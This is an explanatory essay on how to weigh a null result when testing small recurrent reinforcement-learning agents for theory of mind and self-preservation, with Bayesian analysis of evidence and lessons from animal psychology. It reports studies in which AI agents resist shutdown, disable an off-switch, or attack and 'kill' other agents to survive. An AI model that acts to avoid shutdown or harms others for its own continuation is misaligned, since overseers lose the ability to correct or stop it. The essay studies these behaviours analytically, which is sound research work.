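# What it means when a small non-transformer agent shows no theory of mind or self-preservation

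## The claim under test and what counts as a null result

Theory of mind is the capacity to represent what another agent knows, believes, wants or can do, and to use that representation to predict or influence the agent. Self-preservation, in an AI system, means acting to prevent or delay the system's own shutdown, replacement or modification. Some researchers expect both to emerge in any sufficiently capable AI system, whatever its neural network design. Most of the evidence comes from large language models, which combine one design, the transformer, with training on an enormous amount of human writing. An obvious check is to train a small agent of another design without human text and test it for both. The agent may well show neither, and what that null result means depends on exactly what the researchers claimed and on how many things other than the claim being false could have produced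 it.

### Networks and training

A neural network's architecture is the arrangement of its arithmetic operations. Architectures that process sequences, such as sentences or the moves of a game, differ mostly in how they handle earlier inputs.

A transformer keeps a fixed window of tokens (words or word fragments) in full and can directly access any earlier token in it through self-attention. As Antikythera's *Transformers*, a chapter of an online book on intelligence, explains, the network turns each token into a query, compares that query with a key for every token in the window, and weights the value it collects from each token by how well the key matches the query.

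A recurrent network (RNN) has no such access. It reads one input at a time and carries forward a fixed-size list of numbers, the hidden state, by a rule of the form h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t), where x_t is the newest input. Everything the network retains about the past must be in h. Plain recurrent networks lose old information quickly. At a loss of one percent per step, about 13 percent is left after 200 steps. The LSTM (from the 1990s) and the simpler GRU add learned gates that preserve some parts of the hidden state and clear others. State-space models also carry a state forward, but with a mostly linear update that makes training on long sequences fast. Convolutional networks slide small filters across an input, usually an image, and keep no information between frames unless their designers add a memory.

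A network's training is separate from its architecture. A language model gets most of its training in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token in human text. A reinforcement-learning agent trained from scratch starts with random weights and learns without human text. It observes its surroundings, acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the expected total, E[Σ γ^t r_t], where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, a number slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Engineers have trained recurrent networks on text, and they could train a transformer from scratch in a game. Comparing a chatbot with a small recurrent agent therefore changes both the architecture and the training, which makes it hard to attribute the outcome to the architecture.

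### What an agent would have to do

A small agent cannot answer questions about other minds, so a definition of theory of mind has to be based on its behavior. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained GRU agents to cook alongside varied partners in a version of the video game Overcooked. The hidden property was a modest one, the partner's speed at each of two jobs. The agent had to infer that speed from what happened, remember it, and assign the work accordingly.

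An agent that infers something about its partner but doesn't act on it has only half of the property. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates literal theory of mind (predicting another agent) from functional theory of mind (acting on the prediction), and compares language models to a player who correctly predicts rock and then plays scissors. A mute agent can fail in the same way. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from a network's activations, may recover the partner's speed from the hidden state even though the agent behaves the same way with every partner.

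*SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines self-preservation as anything an agent does to stop, put off or undo a decision to shut it down, replace it, limit it or retrain it. The definition makes no claim about intent, and it also works well for other kinds of agents. It excludes three behaviors that can look like self-preservation: checking the facts or trying a legitimate lesser fix first, refusing to take part in the scenario at all, and doing poor work across the whole task. The last exclusion matters a good deal for small agents, because one that never reaches its off-switch may simply be unable to navigate.

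### How strong the claim is

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) made an early and very strong version of the broad claim about self-preservation. He wrote that drives, including self-protection, "will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" unless designers explicitly counteract them. More recently, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told a conference that "any kind of agentic AI will try to stay alive" (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'*).

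Wu and Xiao (2026) propose a similar idea for social and self-related capacities in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*. They cite theory of mind in social primates and uncertainty monitoring in rhesus monkeys, and suggest that each capacity appears when, and plausibly because, an animal's environment rewards it. They hypothesise that sufficiently structured environments can also produce such capacities in artificial agents.

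The architecture-general claim is that a system built on any architecture will have the property if the system is capable enough and learned in an environment where the property is useful. An agent that fails either condition is not a counterexample.

A single counterexample can refute the architecture-general claim, but not the two weaker claims that are often mistaken for it. The first is that a non-transformer can have the property. One convincing positive case establishes this, and no number of failures in other agents refutes it. The second is that the property is common outside transformers. This is a claim about rates, so testing it requires many different agents.

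The best-known argument for self-preservation leads, on a close reading, to commonness. This is the argument from instrumental convergence: staying in operation helps with nearly any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives its conclusion as a statement about what agents are "likely" to do for "a wide range" of goals and situations, and argues that it needs substantial further assumptions before it supports forecasts of catastrophic difficulty in shutting AI systems down. Wording of that kind leaves room for exceptions. One capable agent that ignored its off-switch in a suitable environment would embarrass Omohundro's "any design" and barely touch the convergence argument. (How far any one null result should move an opinion is a question of evidential weight, which needs its own treatment.)

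### Why language models cannot settle the matter

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that theories of instrumental convergence primarily address reinforcement-learning agents, whereas recent tests put language models in scenarios where they must choose between their own interests and those of humans. Language models can also learn survival behaviour from human writing about staying alive, a source the theories do not depend on.

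A survival experiment shows the difficulty. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed eight language models in a 30-by-30 grid world modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents competing for resources. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and it died when its energy ran out. Agents could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt described these rules but included no instruction to survive.

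In the harshest condition, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash attacked in 50 percent, and the other five models never attacked. Claude-3.5-Haiku shared energy in 83.3 percent of its trials. These rates are all multiples of one-sixth, so each is probably based on six trials. Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 percent and Gemini-2.5-Flash's fell to zero, while Gemini-2.5-Pro's stayed at 50 percent.

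In another test the models had to fetch treasure, and in one version the only route crossed a poison zone that the prompt described as deadly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude-3.5-Haiku obeyed in every trial when the route was safe and in a third of trials when it crossed the poison. GPT-4.1, Claude-Sonnet-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro entered the poison zone every time.

Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's response to the game sentence as a hint of genuine survival instinct. It is at least as natural to conclude that the model was continuing a scene, and that the game sentence changed what kind of scene it was. The prompt already had strong human associations, since it told the agents that they could "die" and could "attack and kill" others. The experimenters tried milder wording for the attack and got comparable behaviour, but they don't report trying milder wording for "die".

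They attribute the results to human text. People who write about decisions and scarce resources encode survival heuristics, and a model that learns to predict such writing absorbs them. This explanation is sensible, but it weakens their further conclusion that the behaviour surfaces "regardless of model architecture". All eight systems were commercial language models, and according to Antikythera, transformers powered every major chatbot by the end of 2024. The experiment varied the vendor and the model size, but did not vary the architecture or remove the human text.

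Newer and larger tests have the same limit. Zhang and colleagues ran 15 recent models as agents with software tools and found self-preservation in 26.4 percent of episodes, with rates from 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures matter for safety, because an agent that is only playing a character with a survival instinct can still do real damage through its tools. But they don't show whether the behavior is a habit picked up from human stories or a tendency that any capable agent would develop.

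Wu and Xiao make the general version of this argument using self-reference. When a language model writes "I see the target", nobody can infer that it has developed a representation of itself, because "I" is extremely common in the text it learned to predict. An otherwise untaught agent can also pick up human habits of speech indirectly, when researchers use a language model's output to shape its rewards or to initialize its messages. This worry applies particularly to theory of mind, because human text is in large part a record of people modelling one another. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes how researchers at first took theory of mind to be a by-product of learning language at scale, a claim that others quickly contested in its strong form.

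Wu and Xiao's solution is to train agents from scratch, with no language and no built-in concept of self. They call the human influence on such agents minimal rather than absent, since people still design the environment, the network and the reward. That seems right, but these agents are still a much cleaner test.

### A null result in full

A null result is a finding that a specific agent, after specific training in a specific environment, did not show the property on a specific test in a given number of runs, where a run is one complete training with its own random seed. Each of these details limits what can be concluded from the result. The claim that "recurrent networks have no theory of mind" is a conclusion rather than a null result, and usually a premature one.

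The running example is an imaginary case in which a research group builds a gridworld, a board of 10 by 10 cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. The agent is a GRU with a hidden state of 128 numbers, trained from scratch with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The agent and a scripted partner share a reward for every parcel they fetch and deliver. The partner changes from episode to episode, and some partners are faster at fetching, others at delivering. The direct route to the delivery point crosses a cell with an off-switch, where the agent has a 50 percent chance of freezing until the episode ends. A button away from that route disables the switch. The partner half of this design resembles the Overcooked experiment, and the off-switch half follows a gridworld in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017).

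The group trains the agent five times. In every run, the agent divides the work the same way whoever its partner is, a probe cannot recover the partner's speed from the hidden state, and the agent walks past the button. The agent shows neither theory of mind nor self-preservation, and these two null results may have different causes.

### What could have produced it

The agent may lack the property because nothing in its environment made the property useful. Wu and Xiao give an unusually clear example, though it concerns self-monitoring. They trained pairs of GRU agents, also with 128 numbers in the hidden state, to tell each other a private fact over a channel that sometimes garbled the message. When each agent received an echo of what it had just sent, garbling made it more likely to speak again, by 11.8 percentage points on average and to some degree in all ten runs. Identical agents whose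 echo was silenced throughout training communicated almost as well but showed no such response (a change of −0.2 points). Someone who saw only these agents might have concluded that small GRUs cannot monitor themselves. In the running example, dividing the parcels well or pressing the button may likewise add too little to the agent's reward to matter.

The training algorithm can also be responsible. Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms on their off-switch gridworld, each with a small non-transformer network of two 100-unit layers. A2C, which learns from the consequences of its own current behaviour, learned to press the button. Rainbow, which estimates the value of actions separately from the behaviour that generated the data, was indifferent to interruption.

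A null result may also reflect a flaw in the test. The probe may be too crude, or the evaluation may never put the agent in a situation where a model of its partner would change what it does. Leike and colleagues warn that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that none exists.

Too little capability is the most mundane explanation for a null result, and often a plausible one. An agent that has barely learned to carry parcels can't also take its partner into account, and an agent that navigates the board poorly may never discover what the button does.

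A null result can arise by chance because runs differ. In Wu and Xiao's echo experiment, the agents in all ten runs learned to detect garbled messages internally, but they actively repaired the messages in only three. In five runs they settled on a weak but steady response, and in two their outward behaviour hardly changed. A group that trained a single pair and watched only its behaviour would have had a one-in-five chance of seeing almost no response.

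The remaining possible cause is the architecture, which sometimes makes a behavior impossible. A network without memory, for example, cannot use a fact that it saw only at the first step, however long it trains. But a GRU has memory, so the group in the running example cannot use that argument. To attribute the null result to the GRU, the group would have to rule out the other five causes, or train a transformer from scratch to the same level of ability in the same gridworld and find that the transformer adapts to its partner or heads for the button.

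## How much a null result weighs against a positive one

Anyone who reports that a small agent showed no theory of mind will probably hear that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The slogan comes from nineteenth-century geology. Goranson (2010), in *"Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" (antedated to 1895)*, found it in an 1895 article by Thomas Sheppard about Scandinavian boulders in England. A critic who disputed that ice had carried the boulders there had asked why there was no moraine, the bank of debris that a glacier leaves at its front. Sheppard answered that there could have been an ice sheet even without a moraine, and he credited the slogan to a fellow geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell himself argued from missing evidence that the sea could not have covered the land, because it would have left traces in countless places and geologists had found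 hardly any.

Bell's two positions are compatible, because how much a failed search counts depends on how likely it was to succeed if the thing was there. A search can easily miss one moraine, but it would be very unusual for a sea to leave almost no trace anywhere.

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, shows that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false if taken literally. If finding bear tracks in the snow would make a bear's visit more probable, then searching and finding none must make it less probable, though perhaps only slightly. This holds only if somebody looks and tracks are more likely after a visit than without one. The second condition fails if a friend at the cabin always covers up bear tracks, because clean snow is equally likely whether or not a bear came. A test that could not detect theory of mind in any agent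 would be just as uninformative.

### The Law of Likelihood

Under the Law of Likelihood, an observation O favours hypothesis H1 over hypothesis H2 if Pr(O | H1), the probability of O if H1 is true, is greater than Pr(O | H2). The likelihood ratio, Pr(O | H1) / Pr(O | H2), measures how strongly O favours H1. A ratio of 1 means that O favours neither hypothesis. The odds of H1 against H2 after observing O are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. For example, even odds and a ratio of 4 give odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 percent probability of H1 if there is no third hypothesis.

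A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, so weighing a null result against the architecture-general claim requires choosing a rival claim.

A positive result and a null from the same test can also have very different weights. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates this with two pairs of probabilities. In the first pair, a positive has probability 0.9 under H1 and 0.1 under H2. In the second, the probabilities are 0.009 and 0.001. A positive favours H1 by a ratio of 9 in both cases. A null in the first case has probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, so it favours H2 by a ratio of 9. In the second case, its probabilities are 0.991 and 0.999, so it barely favours H2, by a ratio of about 1.008.

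Recent frameworks for assessing whether AI systems are conscious allow the presence of an indicator to count by a different amount than its absence. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives each indicator of consciousness one likelihood ratio for its presence and another for its absence. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) uses two settings, called support and demandingness, to derive how probable an indicator is when the feature it points to is present and when that feature is absent.

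### Sober's fossils

Sober's main example is about whether two living species share an ancestor. If they do, and evolution is gradual, an organism intermediate in form between them must once have lived. If their ancestry is separate, the probability that an intermediate lived is q. An expedition looking for its fossil succeeds with probability a if the organism existed and 0 if it didn't.

In this example, the ancestry of the two species (the source) affects whether an intermediate organism lived (the trace), which affects whether we find its fossil (the observation). Sober assumes that once an intermediate has lived, the ancestry makes no further difference to a, the chance of digging it up.

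The expedition therefore finds a fossil with probability a under common ancestry and qa under separate ancestry. A find favours common ancestry by

a / (qa) = 1/q.

The quality of the search has dropped out. An expedition that finds nothing favours separate ancestry by

(1 − qa) / (1 − a),

and here the quality of the search matters a great deal. Setting the first ratio above the second and simplifying gives Sober's condition for a find to outweigh a failure:

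a < 1/(1 + q).

Because q is a probability, the right-hand side is at least one half. A find therefore weighs more than a failure whenever an expedition has no better than an even chance of finding an existing intermediate (unless q is 1, when neither result is evidence either way). Suppose q is 0.2, so that a find weighs 5. A failure then weighs only 1.008 if a is 0.01, but 16.2 if a is 0.95, which would make missing fossils a serious problem for common ancestry.

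### From fossils to agents

In the running example, the source is whether theory of mind is general across architectures, the trace is whether this GRU agent has it, and the observation is the result of the gridworld group's test.

A null result can occur even when the claim is true, for two reasons. The agent may lack the property because it is too weak, the gridworld never rewarded the property, or the run was unlucky. Or the agent may have the property and the test may miss it.

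The first break has no counterpart in Sober's model, because common ancestry guarantees that the intermediate existed. The architecture-general claim guarantees the property only in agents that are capable enough and learned in a suitable environment, and a research group is seldom sure that its agent meets either condition. So even if the claim is true, the agent has the property only with some probability r.

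Agent tests also have a fault that Sober's expedition did not. Nobody digs up the fossil of a creature that never lived, but an agent may press the off-switch button because it has a habit of hugging the wall. Writing s for the test's sensitivity and f for its false-positive rate, the probability of a positive under the claim is

p1 = r·s + (1 − r)·f.

The first term is the probability that the agent has the property and the test detects it, and the second is the probability that the agent lacks the property but the test reports it anyway. The probability of a positive under the rival hypothesis, p0, has the same form with a smaller r.

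### When a positive outweighs a null

A positive favours the claim by p1/p0. A null favours the rival by (1 − p0)/(1 − p1). The positive is weightier when

p1(1 − p1) > p0(1 − p0),

which rearranges to

p1 − p0 > (p1 − p0)(p1 + p0).

Since p1 is larger than p0, dividing both sides by p1 − p0 leaves p1 + p0 < 1. So a positive outweighs a null exactly when the two probabilities of a positive add up to less than 1. Sober's condition is the special case a + qa < 1.

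Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, give an equivalent rule for drug tests. They start from even odds that a drug is toxic, then compare confidence that it is toxic after a toxic effect with confidence that it is safe after none. The positive result is more convincing when the test's selectivity (1 minus its false-positive rate) exceeds its sensitivity, provided the two add up to more than 1. Many clinical and psychological tests meet this condition. People also seem to reason roughly this way. When 73 students and staff at Cardiff University rated arguments from 0 to 10, positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27. The source's reliability made a much bigger difference, with averages of 5.58 for reliable sources and 3.21 for unreliable ones.

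We can apply the rule to agents with some invented numbers. In this example, the rival hypothesis is that small non-transformers never have the property, so p0 is the false-positive rate.

| Agent and test | r | s | f | Weight of a positive | Weight of a null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent, mediocre test | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 3.4 | 1.05 |
| Capable agent, good test | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 36 | 3.6 |
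| Weak agent, mediocre test, many false positives | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.15 | 1.04 |
| Very capable agent, sensitive test, many false positives | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

In the first row, p1 is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.068. A positive weighs 0.068/0.02 = 3.4 and a null weighs 0.98/0.932 = 1.05. Someone who first gave the claim a 50 percent chance would raise that to 77 percent after a positive and lower it to 49 percent after a null. I expect most first attempts with small agents to look more like this row than the second, where the same person would go to 97 percent after a positive and 22 percent after a null.

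In the third row the asymmetry nearly vanishes. A positive result carries weight because it is rare when the claim is false, but this test reports the property in one out of five agents that lack it. In the last row p1 + p0 is 1.11, and the null weighs about twice as much as the positive. A null carries that much weight only when the group is nearly certain of its agent and its environment and the test seldom misses the property. Raising the test's sensitivity takes substantial work of its own.

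The weights also depend on the rival. If the weak agent in the first row has the property with probability 0.05 under the rival, half the probability under the claim, then a positive weighs about 1.5 and a null about 1.03. The table's weights are therefore on the high side, because they assume a rival on which small non-transformers never have the property, and that rival is the easiest to tell apart from the claim.

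### Why nulls from similar agents do not multiply

The ratios of independent results multiply, so a hundred independent nulls like the one in the first row would favour the rival by a factor of about 150. Training a hundred small GRUs in the same gridworld would not provide evidence that strong, because their results would not be independent.

Those hundred nulls are far from independent. If the first agent failed because its network was too small or the partner's speed hardly affected the reward, the other ninety-nine probably failed for the same reason. Take the extreme case, in which either all agents of this kind acquire the property or none do. Under the claim, the probability that all do is 0.1. If the test's errors are independent from run to run, n nulls in a row favour the rival by

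1 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (0.5/0.98)^n).

One null gives 1.05, two give 1.08 and ten give 1.11. The ratio can never exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11, however many agents the group trains. For the capable agent and good test in the second row, the ceiling is 5. The first few repetitions help because they make it less likely that the test missed the property. After that, the only doubt left is whether agents of this kind could have acquired the property at all, and training more of them cannot reduce that doubt. Real runs differ, so real cases fall between this extreme and full independence.

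A fault in the test can make long runs of agreement even less informative. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyse police line-ups in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one about 13 percent of the time. They add a 1 percent chance that the line-up is biased, in which case each witness picks the suspect 90 percent of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95 percent. Past a certain point each further witness lowers it, because witnesses at a fair line-up would have disagreed by then. Gunn and colleagues point to a rule in ancient Jewish law that acquitted any defendant the judges condemned unanimously.

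The same thing can happen with nulls. Suppose we test a series of varied agents, each as capable as the one in the second row and independent of the others, and there is a 10 percent chance that a bug makes the test return a null every time. If we could rule out the bug, five nulls would favour the rival by a factor of more than 500. Because we can't, they favour it by a factor of about 9, which is the highest the ratio gets. After 200 straight nulls the ratio is down to about 1.2, because a working test with a false-positive rate of 0.02 should have produced about four false positives by then, and their absence is evidence of the bug.

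Varying the agents, environments and tests is usually the better use of a group's time, but not always. Osimani and Landes show in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* that two agreeing results from one experimental set-up can sometimes confirm a hypothesis more than two from different set-ups. In their model, this depends on whether a biased source would still distinguish well between a true hypothesis and a false one. A test that always returns a null can't distinguish them at all, so the group should change the test.

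### What one result does to each claim

The architecture-general claim is universal, so a single null would refute it if p1 were 1. In practice, research groups are never that sure of their agent, environment and test, and the less sure they are, the less their null weighs against the claim.

A positive result can support the universal claim but never prove it, and its support is weak against a moderate rival hypothesis. Suppose the rival is that only some architectures allow the property, so that the capable agent in the second row has it with probability 0.4. The positive result's weight then drops from 36 to about 1.9, while the null result's weight is about 2.3. The null result is more informative against this rival, as expected for a claim about all architectures.

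The existential claim, that at least one non-transformer can have the property, is different because it can be true even if the property is very rare. Suppose that, under this claim, a given agent has the property with probability 0.01, and that the test has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.02. A null result then weighs against the claim by a factor of 1.009. A positive result weighs in its favour by a factor of only 1.44, because most positives would be false. But a positive gives the group a particular agent to examine further. If closer study lowers the false-positive rate to 0.001, the factor for a positive rises to 10, while the factor for a null remains 1.009.

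The Overcooked agents of Mon-Williams and colleagues are a positive result of this kind. If that finding holds up, a null result from the gridworld group can still count a little against the claim that all such agents have the trait, but not against the claim that some do.

People who test large AI systems describe the asymmetry in terms of lower bounds. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a system that completes a task has conclusively shown that it has the capability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) says it is widely accepted that tests set only a lower bound on capability. It adds that any claim that a model cannot do something is only as good as the effort spent on getting the model to do it.

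"Conclusively" implies a false-positive rate of zero. That is reasonable when the task is to find a software flaw, since anyone who finds one has the ability to find it. It is less reasonable for theory of mind, because an agent in the gridworld might divide the work well by going wherever parcels pile up, without representing anything about its partner.

### Where the numbers come from

All these weights depend on values of r, s and f that somebody has to supply. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, bases a reply to Sober on this point. Sober had charitably interpreted the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to mean that such absence is usually only very weak evidence. Strevens suggests it means instead that absence of evidence is usually not *objective* evidence of absence, where evidence is objective to the extent that scientists can agree on its likelihood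 ratio.

His argument starts from the probability of finding no fossil if the intermediate did exist. That probability depends on where the creature lived, how it might have fossilised and where the expedition dug. Scientists disagree about these background assumptions, and therefore about the probability. They can agree that finding no fossil counts against the intermediate having existed, but they disagree about how much, so they can't tell whether the creature never existed or the search was too short.

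Finding an intermediate fossil avoids this problem in two ways that a failed search does not. If the question is whether the intermediate existed, everyone accepts a find as conclusive, because there would be no fossil to find if it hadn't. If the question is common ancestry, the disputed probabilities of fossilisation and discovery appear in both the numerator and denominator of the ratio and cancel, as a did in Sober's 1/q.

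For agents, the advantage of positives is smaller than Strevens's fossil example suggests. Sensitivity cancels only if the test has no false positives and the agent has some chance of having the property under the rival hypothesis. If the rival hypothesis is that the agent never has the property, a positive weighs 1 + r(s/f − 1), which depends on all three disputed numbers. Suppose two researchers accept the mediocre test of the first row, but one puts r at 0.1 and the other at 0.8. The first would weigh a positive at 3.4 and a null at 1.05, while the second would weigh them at 20 and 1.6. Both would call the positive substantial evidence, but they would be no closer to agreeing on how strong it is.

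Strevens acknowledges that, on his reading, no amount of fruitless searching would count as scientific evidence against an existential claim unless the search covered every possibility. He calls this "a rather extreme doctrine" and presents his account as an interpretation of the slogan rather than a defence of it. The doctrine is probably too extreme for AI research because researchers, unlike fossil hunters, can measure a test's sensitivity on agents known to have the property, and can build a richer environment and train again. Each step narrows the range of defensible numbers.

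A null result that carries very little weight can still help researchers decide what to do next. *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence? (2025)* defends geologists who treat missing traces as evidence even when they had little hope of finding any. In the debate over when plate tectonics began, for example, some geologists infer a late start because older layers lack certain rocks. Those who favour an early start then have to explain the gap, for example by showing that erosion destroyed the rocks or that a hotter Earth never formed them, and geologists can investigate each explanation. The gridworld group could likewise take "this agent does not model its partner" as a working hypothesis and check what else could have produced the result.

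## Checking that the test could have detected the property

Before relying on a null result, a research group should measure its test's sensitivity (how often the test detects the property in agents that have it), because every test of theory of mind also requires other abilities. To pass the parcel test in the running example, the GRU agent has to see its partner, steer around the board and remember several deliveries. If it can't do one of these, it can fail the test even when it estimates the partner's speed well.

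### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, its use on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a child who fails a false-belief test because she doesn't understand the question. In such a test, somebody moves an object while a character is away, and the child has to say where the character will look for it. The book also cites the psychologist Chaz Firestone, who argued in 2020 that comparisons between humans and machines should respect the distinction. They often don't, because human participants may get instructions and practice trials while the model gets only the question.

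Sceptics mostly use the distinction to argue that a machine's high score need not reflect a real capacity. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, point out that it "cuts both ways", so a failure need not show that the capacity is missing. They also mention the worry that, without independent evidence, people can appeal to performance limits to save any theory from any result. A group that suspects its agent's poor memory is hiding a theory of mind should therefore test the agent's memory.

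### Extra demands hide more in weaker systems

Developmental psychologists use the term "task demand" for a feature of a task that makes it harder for reasons unrelated to the capacity being tested. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether such demands reduce the performance of weak language models more than that of strong ones. They gave 13 openly available models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the same problems in a more demanding and a less demanding form.

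For number-pattern analogies and trick problems with a tempting wrong answer, the demanding form required the model to write out the solution, while the easier form only compared the probabilities it gave to fixed options. For predicting the last word of a passage and telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, the demanding form asked the model a question about the text, while the easier form measured the probability the model assigned to the text itself.

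The demanding form generally lowered scores, and it lowered them more in smaller models. The extra drop in smaller models was statistically significant for analogies (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and, only just, grammar (p = 0.046). It was not significant for the trick problems, where larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer. The Pythia family of models showed little change with size in several comparisons. Hu and Frank also tested a single 7-billion-parameter model on analogies and word prediction at ten points in its training, and both abilities appeared earlier with the less demanding form.

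These models are old, all of them are transformers, and none of the four tasks involved theory of mind, so the result supports a worry about small recurrent agents only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable because an agent that can barely do the main task has little capacity left for the incidental difficulties of a test.

More recent work on false beliefs shows that a test's format alone can make a model fail. A base model, which has been pretrained but not further trained to answer questions, may give the right location the higher probability even if it can't reply in the form a test requires. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, therefore scored 17 models by comparing the probabilities of two possible endings to each story. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value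 slot*, told base models that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. When asked for the real colour, the models tended to repeat whichever colour came last. A few worked examples before the question restored correct answers about both the belief and the reality. The examples used different verbs and sentence patterns, so the models could not have copied a rule from them, and the weights had not changed, so the models must already have had the capacity.

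Comparing probabilities can also give results that depend on the test's wording. Kouwenhoven and colleagues ended some stories with "X thinks the book is in the" and others with "X goes to get the book from the". The wording with "thinks" raised scores when the character's belief was false and lowered them when it was true, apparently because models learn from human text that "thinks" often signals a mistake. A study that tested only false beliefs and used only one wording would have overstated or understated the ability, depending on the wording.

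### Reporting a belief and acting on it

An agent without language can't fail because of how a question is formatted, but it can show theory of mind only by acting, which requires other abilities too. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents both by their actions and by questions in the same episodes. Small teams of agents were placed in a simulated household. Each agent knew some private facts, such as which cabinet was the target, and could enter only certain rooms and send only a few messages. A team succeeded if it left everything in the right state. At the end, the experimenters asked each agent what its teammates knew.

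On the harder of two sets of tasks, the seven frontier models answered 45.0 percent of the belief questions correctly on average, but none completed any task in all three of its attempts. Requiring success in all three attempts is a stricter standard than the average used for the belief questions. Counted attempt by attempt, the models completed about 5 percent of the hard tasks, so the gap is slightly smaller but still large.

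The hard set also exaggerates the gap by design. An automated generator wrote the tasks from examples, and 90 percent of the examples for this set were tasks that leading models had failed to complete. On the standard set, where the figure was 80 percent, Gemini-Pro completed 39.2 percent of tasks but answered only 27.5 percent of the belief questions correctly, and Gemini-Flash showed a similar reversal. Acting on a belief is therefore not always harder than answering questions about it, and a group that tests only one of these abilities can get a null result from an agent that would have passed a test of the other.

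Juneja and colleagues checked each task before accepting it, and this check is the most useful part of their design for other experimenters. They revealed every private fact to every agent and discarded the task if the team still failed, because the obstacle then had nothing to do with knowing what others know. Without this check, 51 percent of the generated tasks were physically unsolvable even with full information.

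### What animal psychologists learned from failures

Psychologists who compare the intelligence of different species have argued about failed tests for decades. In *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985), Euan Macphail observed that it was hard to show that any difference in performance between species came from intellect, because it could come from what he called contextual variables, such as perception or motivation. A fish that fails where a rat succeeds may see the shapes poorly, find the required movement awkward or have little interest in the food. Macphail concluded that the best position for the time being was the null hypothesis that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intellect at all.

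His explanation has proved right about several specific failures. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020), a review of research on birds that rejects his conclusion, describes two. In the trap-tube task, an ape has to use a tool to get food out of a tube without letting the food fall into a trap. Apes learned far faster once experimenters let them pull the food towards themselves instead of pushing it away. New Caledonian crows did badly on a task in which a human hand moves a reward from one hiding place to another, but after being trained to follow hands, they did about as well as great apes.

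The best-known reversal concerns theory of mind itself. In the 1990s Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues found that chimpanzees often begged as readily from a person who plainly could not see them as from one who could. Brian Hare and colleagues (2000) instead tested chimpanzees in competition, letting a low-ranking animal and a dominant one into a room from opposite sides, with some of the food behind a barrier where only the low-ranking animal could see it. The low-ranking animals preferred that food. Povinelli and others replied that a simple rule about dominant animals and visible food might explain this, so the positive result also needed checking. Even so, few people would now cite the begging experiments as proof that chimpanzees are insensitive to what others see.

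Testing can never rule out Macphail's argument, because there is always another variable that might explain a failure. The 2020 review notes that varying every variable is often impossible in practice, and in the same year Colombo and Scarf (2020) still attributed every apparent qualitative difference among non-human vertebrates to contextual variables that researchers had overlooked. A defender of the architecture-general claim can likewise answer every negative result by asking for a wider field of view, a longer episode or a cleverer probe.

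M. E. Bitterman proposed an answer in the 1960s called control by systematic variation. Nobody can make a fish exactly as hungry as a rat, but an experimenter can test fish at many levels of hunger. If they fail at every level, hunger is not the reason. Each possible explanation for a failure can be tested this way, and the tests are much easier to run on artificial agents than on fish. But variables can matter in combination, and testing every combination of just five variables with three settings each takes 243 conditions.

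Roger Thomas of the University of Georgia gave a different answer in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis* (1987). He arranged types of learning into eight levels, from habituation (getting used to a stimulus) through conditioning and chains of actions to concepts that combine several conditions. The experimenter adapts the stimuli, responses and rewards to the species and keeps them the same from level to level. If an animal succeeds at one level and fails at the next, poor eyesight or lack of appetite is unlikely to be the reason. The animal might have become tired, but the experimenter can check by returning to an easier level.

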